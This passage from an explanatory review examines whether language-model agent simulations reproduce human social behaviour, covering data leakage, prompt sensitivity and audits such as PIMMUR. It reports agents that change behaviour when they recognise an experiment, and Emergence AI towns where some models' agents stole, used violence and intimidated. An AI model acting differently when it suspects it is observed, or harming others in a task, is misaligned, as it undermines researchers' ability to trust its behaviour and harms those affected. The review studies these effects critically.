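Mixing in random players was bound to improve the match somewhat. Even if the other agents had ignored them, average cooperation on the lattice would have risen from 0.29 to 0.33 and the standard deviation from 0.07 to about 0.11. The researchers also chose 20% random players after comparing several proportions with the human data. They present the random players as an exploratory test, not a correction, which seems right. A realistic group may well include people who act without a plan, but adding random players doesn't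 show how the other members decide.

### How different rules produce the same curve

Suppose a large office records how many of its staff wash their own cups. The share falls from 60% on Monday to 50% on Tuesday, 45% on Wednesday and 42.5% on Thursday.

One explanation is that people copy each other. If each person's chance of washing up is 20% plus half the share who did so the day before, a Monday figure of 60% leads to exactly these numbers. Another is that nobody pays attention to anyone else and enthusiasm simply fades. If everyone starts with a 60% chance and loses half of whatever remains above 40% each day, the numbers are the same. Now suppose the manager makes everyone wash up on Friday:

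| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Next Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff copy each other | 60% | 50% | 45% | 42.5% | 100% | 70% |
| Enthusiasm fades | 60% | 50% | 45% | 42.5% | 100% | 41% |

The manager's order has a lasting effect only if people copy each other. The two curves agreed perfectly for four days, so comparing them over that period, even with more precision, could not have revealed this.

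A group average doesn't show the reasons for individual choices. Llama 4's agents may reach roughly the human level of cooperation by reacting too strongly in some situations and too weakly, or in the wrong direction, in others. These errors can cancel out under the original conditions but may not when the payoffs or neighbours change. A cooperation curve that matches the human one is therefore somewhat useful for forecasting under nearly the same conditions, but a poor basis for predicting the effect of a new rule.

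### Matching people on social media

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what each person saw before acting, which makes decision rules harder to compare. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) argue in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that researchers should first test how well each part of a simulation imitates real users, and report any errors they find along with the simulation's results. They did this for political posts and replies on X, in English and German.

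A small Llama model that saw examples of a user's past replies in its prompt was poor at imitating the next one, scoring 0.019 in English on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on real replies raised this to 0.239, but the same method reached only 0.021 in German. The researchers had collected almost 100 times as many English replies as German ones, and the model had probably seen far more English in its earlier training too. They advise testing a simulation in the setting where it will be used, since success in English didn't carry over to German.

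They also trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. In English it was right 97% of the time, but users had replied to half the posts in the test, and real users reply to very few of the posts they see. If a user replies to one post in 100, a classifier with the same error rates would almost always predict that reply, but it would also predict about three that never happened. A simulated network built on it would have nearly four times as many replies as the real one.

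*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (James He, Felix Wallis and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for whole groups. In an online society of 33,299 chatbots, communities formed around a shared language. Among the 17,746 bots that mainly used English, communities also formed around similar posts. People sort themselves in much the same way, but the match is very loose. Conversation nearly requires a shared language, and finding the same tendency in bots doesn't show that it is as strong as in people. James He works for Artificial Societies, a company that, judging by its name, may have an interest in the result.

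### Borrowing habits from real players

The best evidence that groups of agents can resemble groups of people comes from Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They gave agents descriptions of how real people had behaved in earlier games, then compared the agents' behavior with that of different people playing under different rules. The tests covered public-goods games, three-player bargaining and variations on the money-request game.

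A language model read each earlier player's record and scored the player's habits from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each score. For example, a player who contributed 20 points, saw two others give nothing and then contributed 4 would score high on withdrawing after others behave badly. The researchers tried one habit at a time in the agents' prompts and kept the one that brought the simulated results closest to the human results. They fixed that choice before moving on to the new games. The models were GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before the human results became public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised those results.

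Na and colleagues converted Wasserstein distances to a score:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{uninformed}} - D_{\text{agents}}}{D_{\text{uninformed}} - D_{\text{people}}}$$

$D_{\text{uninformed}}$ is the distance between people and a simple baseline, such as players who choose at random. $D_{\text{people}}$ is the expected distance between two samples of people. If these distances are 0.30 and 0.05, and the agents' distance from people is 0.12, the agents score $100 \times 0.18 / 0.25 = 72$. A score of 100 means the agents are as close to the observed people as another group of people would be.

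| | No description | Best general-purpose persona | One selected habit | All recorded habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

In the public goods game, the selected habit was to withdraw after others behaved badly. This resembles the conditional cooperation that let SILICA's classic agents reproduce the decline in people's contributions. Many language models may lack this reaction unless their prompt supplies it, which would explain why a single habit helped so much. However, Na and colleagues measured each group's earnings over a whole game, not its contributions in each round, so their result doesn't show that the agents' contributions changed over time as people's do.

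A habit chosen for one game could make the agents worse in another. When Na and colleagues took the habit selected for money requests and used it in public-goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far below the baseline. The best habits also changed with the language model, so a researcher can't just copy the list. Without earlier human data from a similar game, the researcher would have no way to choose a habit.

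The score for money requests also misses a serious error, because Na and colleagues combined games with different payoffs before comparing the requests. If people asked for 12 points under one set of payoffs and 18 under another, and agents did the opposite, the combined requests would match perfectly even though the agents were wrong in every game. When the researchers compared requests separately for each set of payoffs, agents with no description did better than those with the selected habit.

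## When agents recognise the experiment or are told how to behave

Na and colleagues wrote real players' habits into agents' prompts, but they tested the agents against different people under new rules. Without such a test, a researcher who prompts for a behaviour and then observes it learns only that the model follows instructions. A result can also come from the model's training data, which includes accounts of many of the experiments researchers often repeat.

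Suppose Marta, Ivo, Lena and Ruth all tell Omar that the fire drill is on Tuesday, though he has read a notice that says Thursday. A researcher wants to know whether Omar will give in to the majority, and he does. There are three ways in which the prompt or the training data could have supplied this result:

- Steering, where the prompt tells Omar that people tend to go along with their colleagues and that he should too.
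- Experiment recognition, where the model identifies the scene as a famous conformity experiment and has Omar act like a typical participant.
- Recall, where the model repeats a published result because it has read many accounts of people who gave in.

Recognition and recall often occur together, but a model can name an experiment and still answer by reasoning about the question, or repeat a published result without being able to name the experiment. A researcher can test for steering by deleting the instruction, for recognition by disguising the experiment, and for recall by changing the situation so that the published result no longer makes sense.

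### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* audits 576 simulations from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. It takes its name from the initials of six criteria:

| Criterion | What a simulation has to do | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Let agents respond to each other, not to invented figures about a group | 92.6% |
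| Memory | Let agents remember earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Avoid instructions that push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Keep the model from identifying the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Compare the results with data on people | 36.1% |

The percentages exclude simulations whose papers gave too little detail to judge. Only 14 of the 576 (2.4%) met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The rest had no clear failures, but their papers gave too little information to judge all six.

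To test for recognition, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then prompted the models to forget the instructions and name "the social phenomenon that the user is studying on you". The models named it correctly 65.2% of the time. The same models also checked the instructions for steering and flagged 50.6% of them. A simulation failed the recognition criterion if at least three of the six models recognised the phenomenon, and the steering criterion if at least three flagged its instructions.

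Agents recognised the experiment most often in classic games. Every ultimatum and dictator game that the researchers could judge failed the recognition test, while 87.5% of open-ended societies like Smallville passed.

The recognition test probably overstates how often agents recognise the experiment. Its question is leading, because it tells the model that it is being studied and suggests that the study may repeat a known experiment. An agent in a simulated conversation gets no such hint. The six models tested were also not the ones that produced most of the results. At least four of them came out after the last of the audited papers, so their training data may include some of those papers, which the older models playing the agents could not have been trained on.

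In a pilot on 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o recognised the simulation 50.8% of the time. The researchers think the rise to 65.2% suggests that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of simulations. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same prompts.

The steering figure depends heavily on which model judges the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The six models averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. If a model and a human each flagged half of the simulations, a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on about three quarters of them. A vote among six models may be more reliable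 than one model, but the audit doesn't give a kappa for the combined verdict.

Some of the flagged instructions are probably rules of the game. Only 13.3% of simulations of hidden-role games such as Mafia passed the steering test, but it is hard for an agent to play a secret murderer without being told to avoid detection. Similarly, a simulation in which each agent acts only once fails the Memory criterion, even if it copies a human experiment in which each person also acted only once.

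The audit is therefore good evidence that the prompt or training data could have produced the result in many designs, but much weaker evidence of how often they did. Researchers can find that out only by changing a design and running it again.

### Following the herd

The audit's researchers reran five studies. Four were the experiments on fake news, the telephone game, social balance and network growth. The fifth was a 2025 study of herd behaviour by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, in which an agent answers a multiple-choice question after reading the answers of fictitious other agents, which the researcher writes into the prompt.

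In the rerun, the other agents do exist. The program checks which answer GPT-4o mini prefers on its own, then instructs a group of agents to favour a different one. The tested agent talks with them for four turns, without seeing a list of their answers, then chooses an answer. The questions are 198 hard science problems and 1,954 questions about everyday social situations, so the overall result depends almost entirely on the second set.

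According to the audit, agents switched to the group's answer less often in the new version, and in some settings the herd effect vanished. The reported odds ratio is 1.54. If it compares the two versions, and agents in the original switched half the time, they would still have switched about 39% of the time in the new one, so the effect would be smaller but not gone. But the formula that the researchers give for this analysis includes only the agent's confidence in its own answer and in the others, not which version the agent was in, so it's unclear what the 1.54 measures.

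The rerun also changed how much the agent knew. Someone who reads that eight colleagues chose B knows the exact size of the majority, while someone who chats with them has to work it out. Agents may have switched less because they no longer recognised a conformity experiment, or because they were less sure what the majority thought. A visible count can also be realistic, since people see one in the likes under a post. As with the telephone game, the better version is the one closer to the human situation under study, and the rerun has no human results to compare with either version.

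### The naming-game dispute

The naming game has drawn the sharpest argument over recall. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and the prompt's rules gave points for a match and a penalty for a mismatch. The prompt also listed the agent's last five rounds, but described only a two-player game and never mentioned a larger group. With all four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter.

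Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the program contains a rule that narrows an agent's stored options to the last letter that matched, which makes later matches more likely. They also objected that the models had already been trained on text about such games, a problem known as data leakage. They showed the game's description to 14 models and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating the successful choice. Many, though fewer, also predicted that everyone would converge.

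The paper's title suggests that a convention agents worked out for themselves would look the same in the data as one they took from a textbook. Replacing the letters with strange symbols wouldn't help tell the two apart, because a model can recognise the game from its structure.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the advice the models gave would prevent a population from agreeing. If Marta and Ivo settle on F while Lena and Ruth settle on J, and everyone sticks to what worked, the two pairs will never agree. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they faced one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. The models therefore seemed to be treating the task as a two-player game rather than as one of the group experiments in the literature.

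The original study's results support this argument. In one test with two letters, agents that succeeded in their first round kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that failed switched 97.3% of the time. If they always did so, the number of agents using each letter would never change. When Marta says M and Lena says Q, both fail and switch, which still leaves one M and one Q. When both say the same letter, both succeed and keep it. Agreement therefore has to come from how agents respond to longer histories.

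These longer histories also produced preferences that the agents could not have learned from the literature, which predicts that a convention will form but not that M should beat Q. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a committed minority could overturn an established letter, which shouldn't happen if the agents were following a script that ends in agreement. This rules out a very rigid script, but not a model that has learned from books on game theory to match its recent partners' choices, since such a model would switch too. Neither side has shown how a model would behave without training on text about coordination.

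The original study explicitly doesn't treat its agents as stand-ins for people. Leakage does little to weaken a finding about AI systems, since deployed models will have been trained on the same texts about coordination games. It would weaken a claim about people more, because most people haven't read those texts.

### An offer of 37 points

Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage may spoil other experiments. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about the ultimatum game, and most replied that they had based their choices on existing research.

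Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* presents the SILICA benchmark, which tests whether agents rely on recall. The benchmark changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer loses. In the changed ultimatum game, a player who refuses an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing.

Suppose the offer is 37 points. In the usual game, accepting earns 37 points and refusing earns none. People mostly refuse offers below about a third of the total, so most would accept 37. In the changed game, refusing earns 40 points, 3 more than accepting. A model that repeats the human result will accept, while one that compares the payoffs will refuse.

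| Offer | Typical human response in the usual game | Best response when refusal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 37 | Accept | Refuse |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 can therefore distinguish recall from calculation. In Bin Tareaf's first design, the same model made and received the offers, and seven of nine models never made an offer in this range. He then gave every model a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points, including 33 and 37.

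Only one of the twelve models responded as the payoffs required. R1-Distill, the only one trained to reason at length, refused offers of 37 points or less more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. When refusing began to earn points, two models raised the minimum offer they accepted, two lowered it and three left it unchanged. Three others never showed a clear minimum. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted all 540 offers, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

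The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, is Bin Tareaf's clearest case of recall. In the changed game, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. This limit is close to the human one, but accepting those two offers earned it 7 and 3 points less than refusing would have. It had no such limit in the usual game, the one the human studies describe, where a model that had memorised the human pattern should have shown it first. It may instead have responded to the greater reward for refusing but miscalculated.

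One result from the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to explain without recall. People often defect in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate. SILICA's changed version of the game makes cooperation the better choice in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. The payoffs don't reward this late defection, but it resembles what people do in the published experiments.

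Most of SILICA's failures look more like insensitivity to payoffs than like recall. This is also a problem for using these models as stand-ins for people, because people would notice a guaranteed 40 points.

### The same list in the same order

In SILICA's naming game, models appeared to recall a convention, but the cause turned out to be simpler. Six models agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. Bin Tareaf had kept full records for five of them, and in those five, both agents chose the same name in each of the first 20 interactions. He first concluded that the models were recalling a convention instead of forming one.

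Then he noticed that every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and that the winner was always the first on the list. The program also filled in the first name whenever it couldn't read an agent's reply. He gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The same five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions, so the shared list had hidden some real negotiation. A sixth, Gemma-2, went from 130 interactions to 250. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

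Most of the models still settled on the same name as before, so they must also have shared a preference for the name itself. This preference comes from training, but the models aren't recalling a published finding, because no study reports that groups of people like that name best. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for each agent from the start, so a shared order can't explain their results. Even so, populations offered the full alphabet always settled on A, which shows a similar preference.

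### Telling a model which experiment it is in

None of these tests varies whether the model recognises the experiment it is in. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) came closer by running the same tasks with and without the experiment's name in the prompt. It also replaced the textbook version of each task with an invented one of the same structure, to test whether the effect depended on familiar content.

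One of the tasks was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge which of three lines matches another after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. By Bose's estimate, people go along with the group about 37% of the time. In his version, five scripted agents give the wrong answer before the tested model replies. The invented version uses strings of symbols instead of lines. The table shows how often each model conformed, in per cent:

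| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

Naming the experiment greatly changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but barely affected the two Llama models. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often gave the right answer in its explanation and then chose the group's answer instead, so in those cases it hadn't misjudged the lines.

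Bose also tried a persona that "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to conform. With this persona and the experiment's name, Llama 3.3 70B did conform 46.2% of the time on the lines, but only 3.8% on the symbols. The drop suggests it was recalling the textbook experiment, though the comparison is less reliable because the Llama models also found the symbols harder to judge. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed 96.7% of the time on the lines and 85.8% on the symbols, so it depended much less on familiar material.

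Bose ran four more experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. Three of them tested well-known errors of judgment. Framing is a change in people's choices when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains. Anchoring is the pull of a number that someone has just seen on their next estimate. The sunk-cost effect makes people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. In the table, 0 means no effect:

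| Effect | Unnamed | Named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, textbook scenario | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Framing, invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 | |
| Anchoring, facts the model knows | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | |
| Sunk cost, both versions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named it. It was even stronger in the invented scenario, so the model wasn't simply repeating the textbook numbers, but it may have learned how people generally behave in framing experiments. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring. The model ignored the anchor when it could answer without it and copied it when it couldn't, which is sensible if the anchor is the only information available. Nothing that Bose tried produced a sunk-cost effect. The model's training data presumably covered sunk costs too, so training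 on descriptions of an effect doesn't guarantee that a model will show it.

However, the named prompts don't isolate recognition. A prompt that describes the task as a replication of the "Asch conformity experiment" includes the word "conformity", which a model could treat as an instruction. Bose suggests, but hasn't yet tried, giving the wrong name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study. If the model still conformed, it would be responding to the task itself, but if it started copying numbers, it would be following the label.

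### When the model refuses to take part

Bose's last experiment tested whether people favour their own group when the groups are arbitrary, such as people who supposedly prefer the painter Klee to Kandinsky. The model had to divide points between members of the two groups. Without a persona, it refused 14.4% of the time when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 23.8% when it did. For groups formed by an explicit coin toss, naming the experiment instead reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. With either an agreeable or a disagreeable persona, the model refused at most 4.4% of the time.

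Refusals can distort the results from the agents that do answer. Suppose 50 of 100 agents would favour their own group, the other 50 would divide the points equally, and 24 of the 100 refuse. If all 24 would have divided the points equally, 50 of the remaining 76 (66%) show favouritism. If all 24 would have favoured their own group, only 26 of the 76 (34%) do. A researcher comparing two prompts with different refusal rates could therefore measure a change in favouritism even if the prompts changed only which agents answered.

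Bose nearly missed the refusals because his program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. The model used a curly one, so the program counted the refusals as unreadable answers.

### Does recognising an experiment change the answer?

The audit treats recognition as a threat because a model that recognises the experiment may produce the behaviour that seems expected of a participant. In the social-balance experiment, agents that could see everyone's ties often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is some direct evidence of recognition. Whether recognition changes behaviour needs a separate test. In the one simple test so far, Bin Tareaf asked SILICA's models separately whether they could name each experiment, and their answers didn't predict any of the behavioural results. With only twelve models, though, the test could have missed a moderate connection.

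Human participants also try to work out what a study is about. Psychologists call the cues that reveal its purpose demand characteristics, a term that Martin Orne made famous in 1962. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes an earlier hypnosis study by Orne in which the effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the size of the effects.

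The same paper describes a framework by Corneille and Lush (2023) that helps explain the difference. A participant can change the result only if they know the hypothesis, want to comply with it and are able to. The audit's recognition test measures only awareness. In Bose's conformity task, naming the experiment gave gpt-oss-120B and the two Llama models the same information and an equally easy way to comply, but only gpt-oss-120B changed its answers, so the information in the prompt doesn't explain why the models differed.

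People can also bring outside knowledge into a naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which several human participants guessed that their partner had changed. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. They call this a human form of data leakage, though the students may have thought that way before choosing economics.

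A simulation is still more vulnerable than a human study. In a group of 25 people, perhaps five will guess the hypothesis, and the researcher can ask everyone afterwards and compare those who guessed with those who didn't. But 25 agents running on the same model were all trained on the same text, so if one recognises the experiment, most of the others probably will too, and the researcher may have no unaware agents to compare them with.

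A good test would therefore compare versions of a task that give agents the same information and payoffs but differ in how closely they resemble the famous experiment. The researcher would also show each version to a separate copy of the model, outside the simulation, and prompt it to identify what is being studied. If agents' behaviour changed along with recognition while everything else stayed the same, that would strongly support the audit's concern. The audit's own reruns don't meet this standard because they usually also changed what agents knew.

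*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests another approach, using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, which is meant to contain no information from after 1930. Asch did his conformity experiments in the 1950s, so if agents running on such a model gave in to a unanimous majority, they couldn't be repeating his results. They might still be repeating what characters do in old novels, and they would be poorly suited to a study of a modern office.

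## How far results depend on wording, model and number of runs

The wording or layout of a prompt can affect what agents do, even if it doesn't push them towards a result or give away the experiment. Suppose simulated office workers are friendly when a researcher describes them in full sentences but hostile when the same facts are in bullet points. Because only the format changed, the researcher can't learn much about real offices from either result.

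A perturbation is a deliberate change made to test whether a result holds. It is clearly a fault if the result changes when the same information is only reformatted, as with the bullet points. A changed result may not be a fault if the perturbation alters the situation itself. For example, an office that turns hostile when its staff doubles could reveal something about large offices.

### One persona in three layouts

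Ye and colleagues argued for testing this in a position paper in May 2026, and Ye, Cao and colleagues published a fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), in October. In both papers, two agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour. The researchers wrote the persona as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a table with labels such as "Goal" and "Strategy". They ran each version 30 times on each of four models.

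GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullets. The table gives the change in cooperation for all four models, in percentage points:

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Largest difference between memory formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 13.8 |
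| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 1.0 |

The position paper had put the drop from prose to bullets at 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The bullets changed the wording slightly as well as the layout. For example, "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" became "Maximize your long-term payoff". But the table contains almost the same phrases as the bullets, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with the prose. The new wording alone therefore can't explain the drop in cooperation.

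For the last column, agents saw the earlier rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The format mattered little for most models, and Gemini's 13.8-point difference could be chance. A researcher who had tested only the memory format, or only DeepSeek, would have thought the simulation was stable.

Some wording changes are harder to classify. When the prompt described the same payoffs in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more. People might also cooperate more if defecting were called exploitation, so this sensitivity could be realistic. A third version called defecting "riskier", although in any single round defecting earns more whatever the other player does. That label does more than reword the rules, because it adds a misleading claim about the game.

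### Does interaction magnify small differences?

Ye and colleagues call it a "butterfly effect" when a small change in one agent's behaviour spreads through interaction. For example, if two agents repay every defection with another, a single defection out of suspicion in round two can set off retaliation that lasts the remaining eight rounds.

To look for this effect, the researchers also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied the opponent's last move. Changing the persona from prose to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points when two agents played each other. Claude and Gemini also reacted more strongly in pairs, but DeepSeek's cooperation shifted by 10 points against the programs and only 1 point in pairs. Interaction between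 agents can also hide a model's sensitivity to format. When the table replaced prose, GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by 59 points against the programs but only 1 point between two agents.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, most sensible players would soon defect against a program that always defects, whatever the layout of their persona, which lowers the average sensitivity measured against programs. Second, the prompt tells an agent playing a program that its opponent follows a fixed, unknown policy, but tells an agent playing another agent that its opponent is a model with the same kind of prompt. An agent that expects its opponent to reason as it does then has an extra reason to cooperate, so the extra sensitivity in pairs may come partly from the prompt rather than from interaction. Either way, a researcher can't judge how sensitive a group will be by testing one agent alone.

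### An echo chamber with frozen opinions

The second case study simulates 100 social-media users who discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, some agents see recent posts from their neighbours in a fixed network, then post, repost, reply or stay silent. Each agent keeps the same opinion throughout, so the simulation can show whom agents respond to but not whether discussion makes opinions more extreme.

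The main measure is assortativity, which compares the share of reposts and replies that stay within an opinion group with the share expected if agents chose without regard to opinion:

$$r = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{expected share}}{1 - \text{expected share}}$$

If 55% of interactions stay within a group and random choice would give 40%, then $r = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25$. A value of 0 means opinion has no effect on whom agents respond to, and 1 means they respond only to their own side.

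In the May paper, Ye and colleagues compared three starting networks that gave every agent the same number of neighbours but differed slightly in how many of those neighbours were like-minded. Assortativity in the conversations rose from 0.142 in the network with the fewest like-minded neighbours to 0.247 and then 0.287 in the other two. The share of interactions within a group was 46% in the first network and about 54% in the others. The researchers use a rather arbitrary threshold of 50% for the start of an echo chamber. Even in the network at 46%, agents favoured their own side more than chance would predict.

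Real echo chambers presumably also depend on who knows whom, so this effect is not a flaw in the simulation, but it limits the claim to similar networks. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters or opponents of regulation also changed how strong the echo chamber was, but not whether one formed.

The effect of feed size was less stable. In May, showing agents up to 10 posts instead of 5 raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, with the same model, feed size made almost no difference (0.001, confidence interval −0.018 to 0.021), but raising the chance of being active from 30% to 50% increased assortativity by 0.068. The October interval for feed size excludes the May estimate of 0.030. The May tests didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the earlier effect may have been a fluke, but neither paper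 explains the reversal.

The October study also rewrote the users' profiles as prose instead of a list. With GPT-5.2, this lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most like-minded starting networks in May. The agents almost always chose the same kind of action as before, but responded to the other side about 5 percentage points more often. This may be because the list gives an agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2, while the prose puts it in words. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, agents responded to the other side about 7 points less often. So the same rewriting could weaken or strengthen an echo chamber, depending on the model.

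### Swapping two words

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf used his SILICA benchmark to compare twelve small models with human results in classic games. He also changed one feature of a game at a time and compared ten runs of the new version with runs of the original, 30 for most models. Changing only how information was presented affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), while changing what the agents were told or how the game was set up affected it in 56 of 111 (50%).

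Re-rendering rarely mattered, but a few of its effects were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 points for Qwen3-14B, from 85% to about 27%, and by 40 points for Llama 3.1. In the naming game, agents running on Phi-3 agreed on a name in 90% of runs when their persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table.

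The figure of 8 in 71 probably understates the problem. With only ten runs of each new version, the tests could miss moderate effects. Bin Tareaf's other category also includes some changes that few researchers would want to affect a finding about people, such as making the model's word choice less random. An instruction to reason step by step before answering, which a researcher might add just to get more careful answers, cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

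Other changes in this category should affect results. Gemma-2 agents stopped cooperating entirely when given a self-interested persona, as one would expect if agents follow their personas. But with the same kind of persona, Llama 3.1 agents went from never agreeing on a name to always agreeing. A reported failure can therefore depend on the prompt as much as a reported success can.

### The same town with different models

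The choice of model can affect results more than anything in the prompt. In SILICA's original Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated 7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 100%, although the two models are about the same size and come from the same developer.

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a more elaborate comparison. The company built five identical virtual towns and changed only the model behind the agents. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), each town had ten agents, who had to earn a digital currency to stay alive and could choose from more than 120 actions, including theft and violence. The simulations were meant to last 15 days. The table combines figures from Emergence AI, Huxiu and Fortune (2026):

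| Model | Crimes | Outcome for the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within 4 days |
| A mix of models | 352 | Three survived |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day while they lasted, but Gemini's total was far higher because its town lasted longer. Huxiu reports that GPT's agents starved because they kept discussing cooperation without earning anything. Claude agents took up theft and intimidation in the mixed town, so a model may behave differently among other models than among copies of itself.

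If a researcher had used one of these towns to predict how people would behave under the same rules, the prediction would have depended almost entirely on the model. The results don't show how the companies' best models rank, because several of the models tested are smaller or faster versions.

Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the numbers varied but the general pattern held. The published figures come from one run that the company considers representative. Without the other runs, readers can't tell whether Gemini's town would have 60 or 600 crimes if it were run again. The difference between Claude's peaceful town and Grok's, which died out, is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences could easily be.

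### Why 100 agents are not 100 observations

Agents in the same run influence each other, so ten agents in one town, or 100 users on one network, are not ten or 100 independent observations. If Ivo happens to tell Lena about Marta's job application on Monday, most of the office may know by Friday, and if he doesn't, perhaps nobody will. Counting four informed colleagues as four separate pieces of evidence that secrets spread would count Ivo's one decision four times.

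Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of agents and $m$ is the number in each run. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike agents in the same run are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. The denominator is called the design effect.

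With 100 agents in one run and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$, so the agents are worth about 17 independent observations. Splitting them into more runs helps a great deal:

| Arrangement of 100 agents | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 | 100 | 17 | 3 |
| Ten runs of 10 | 100 | 69 | 27 |

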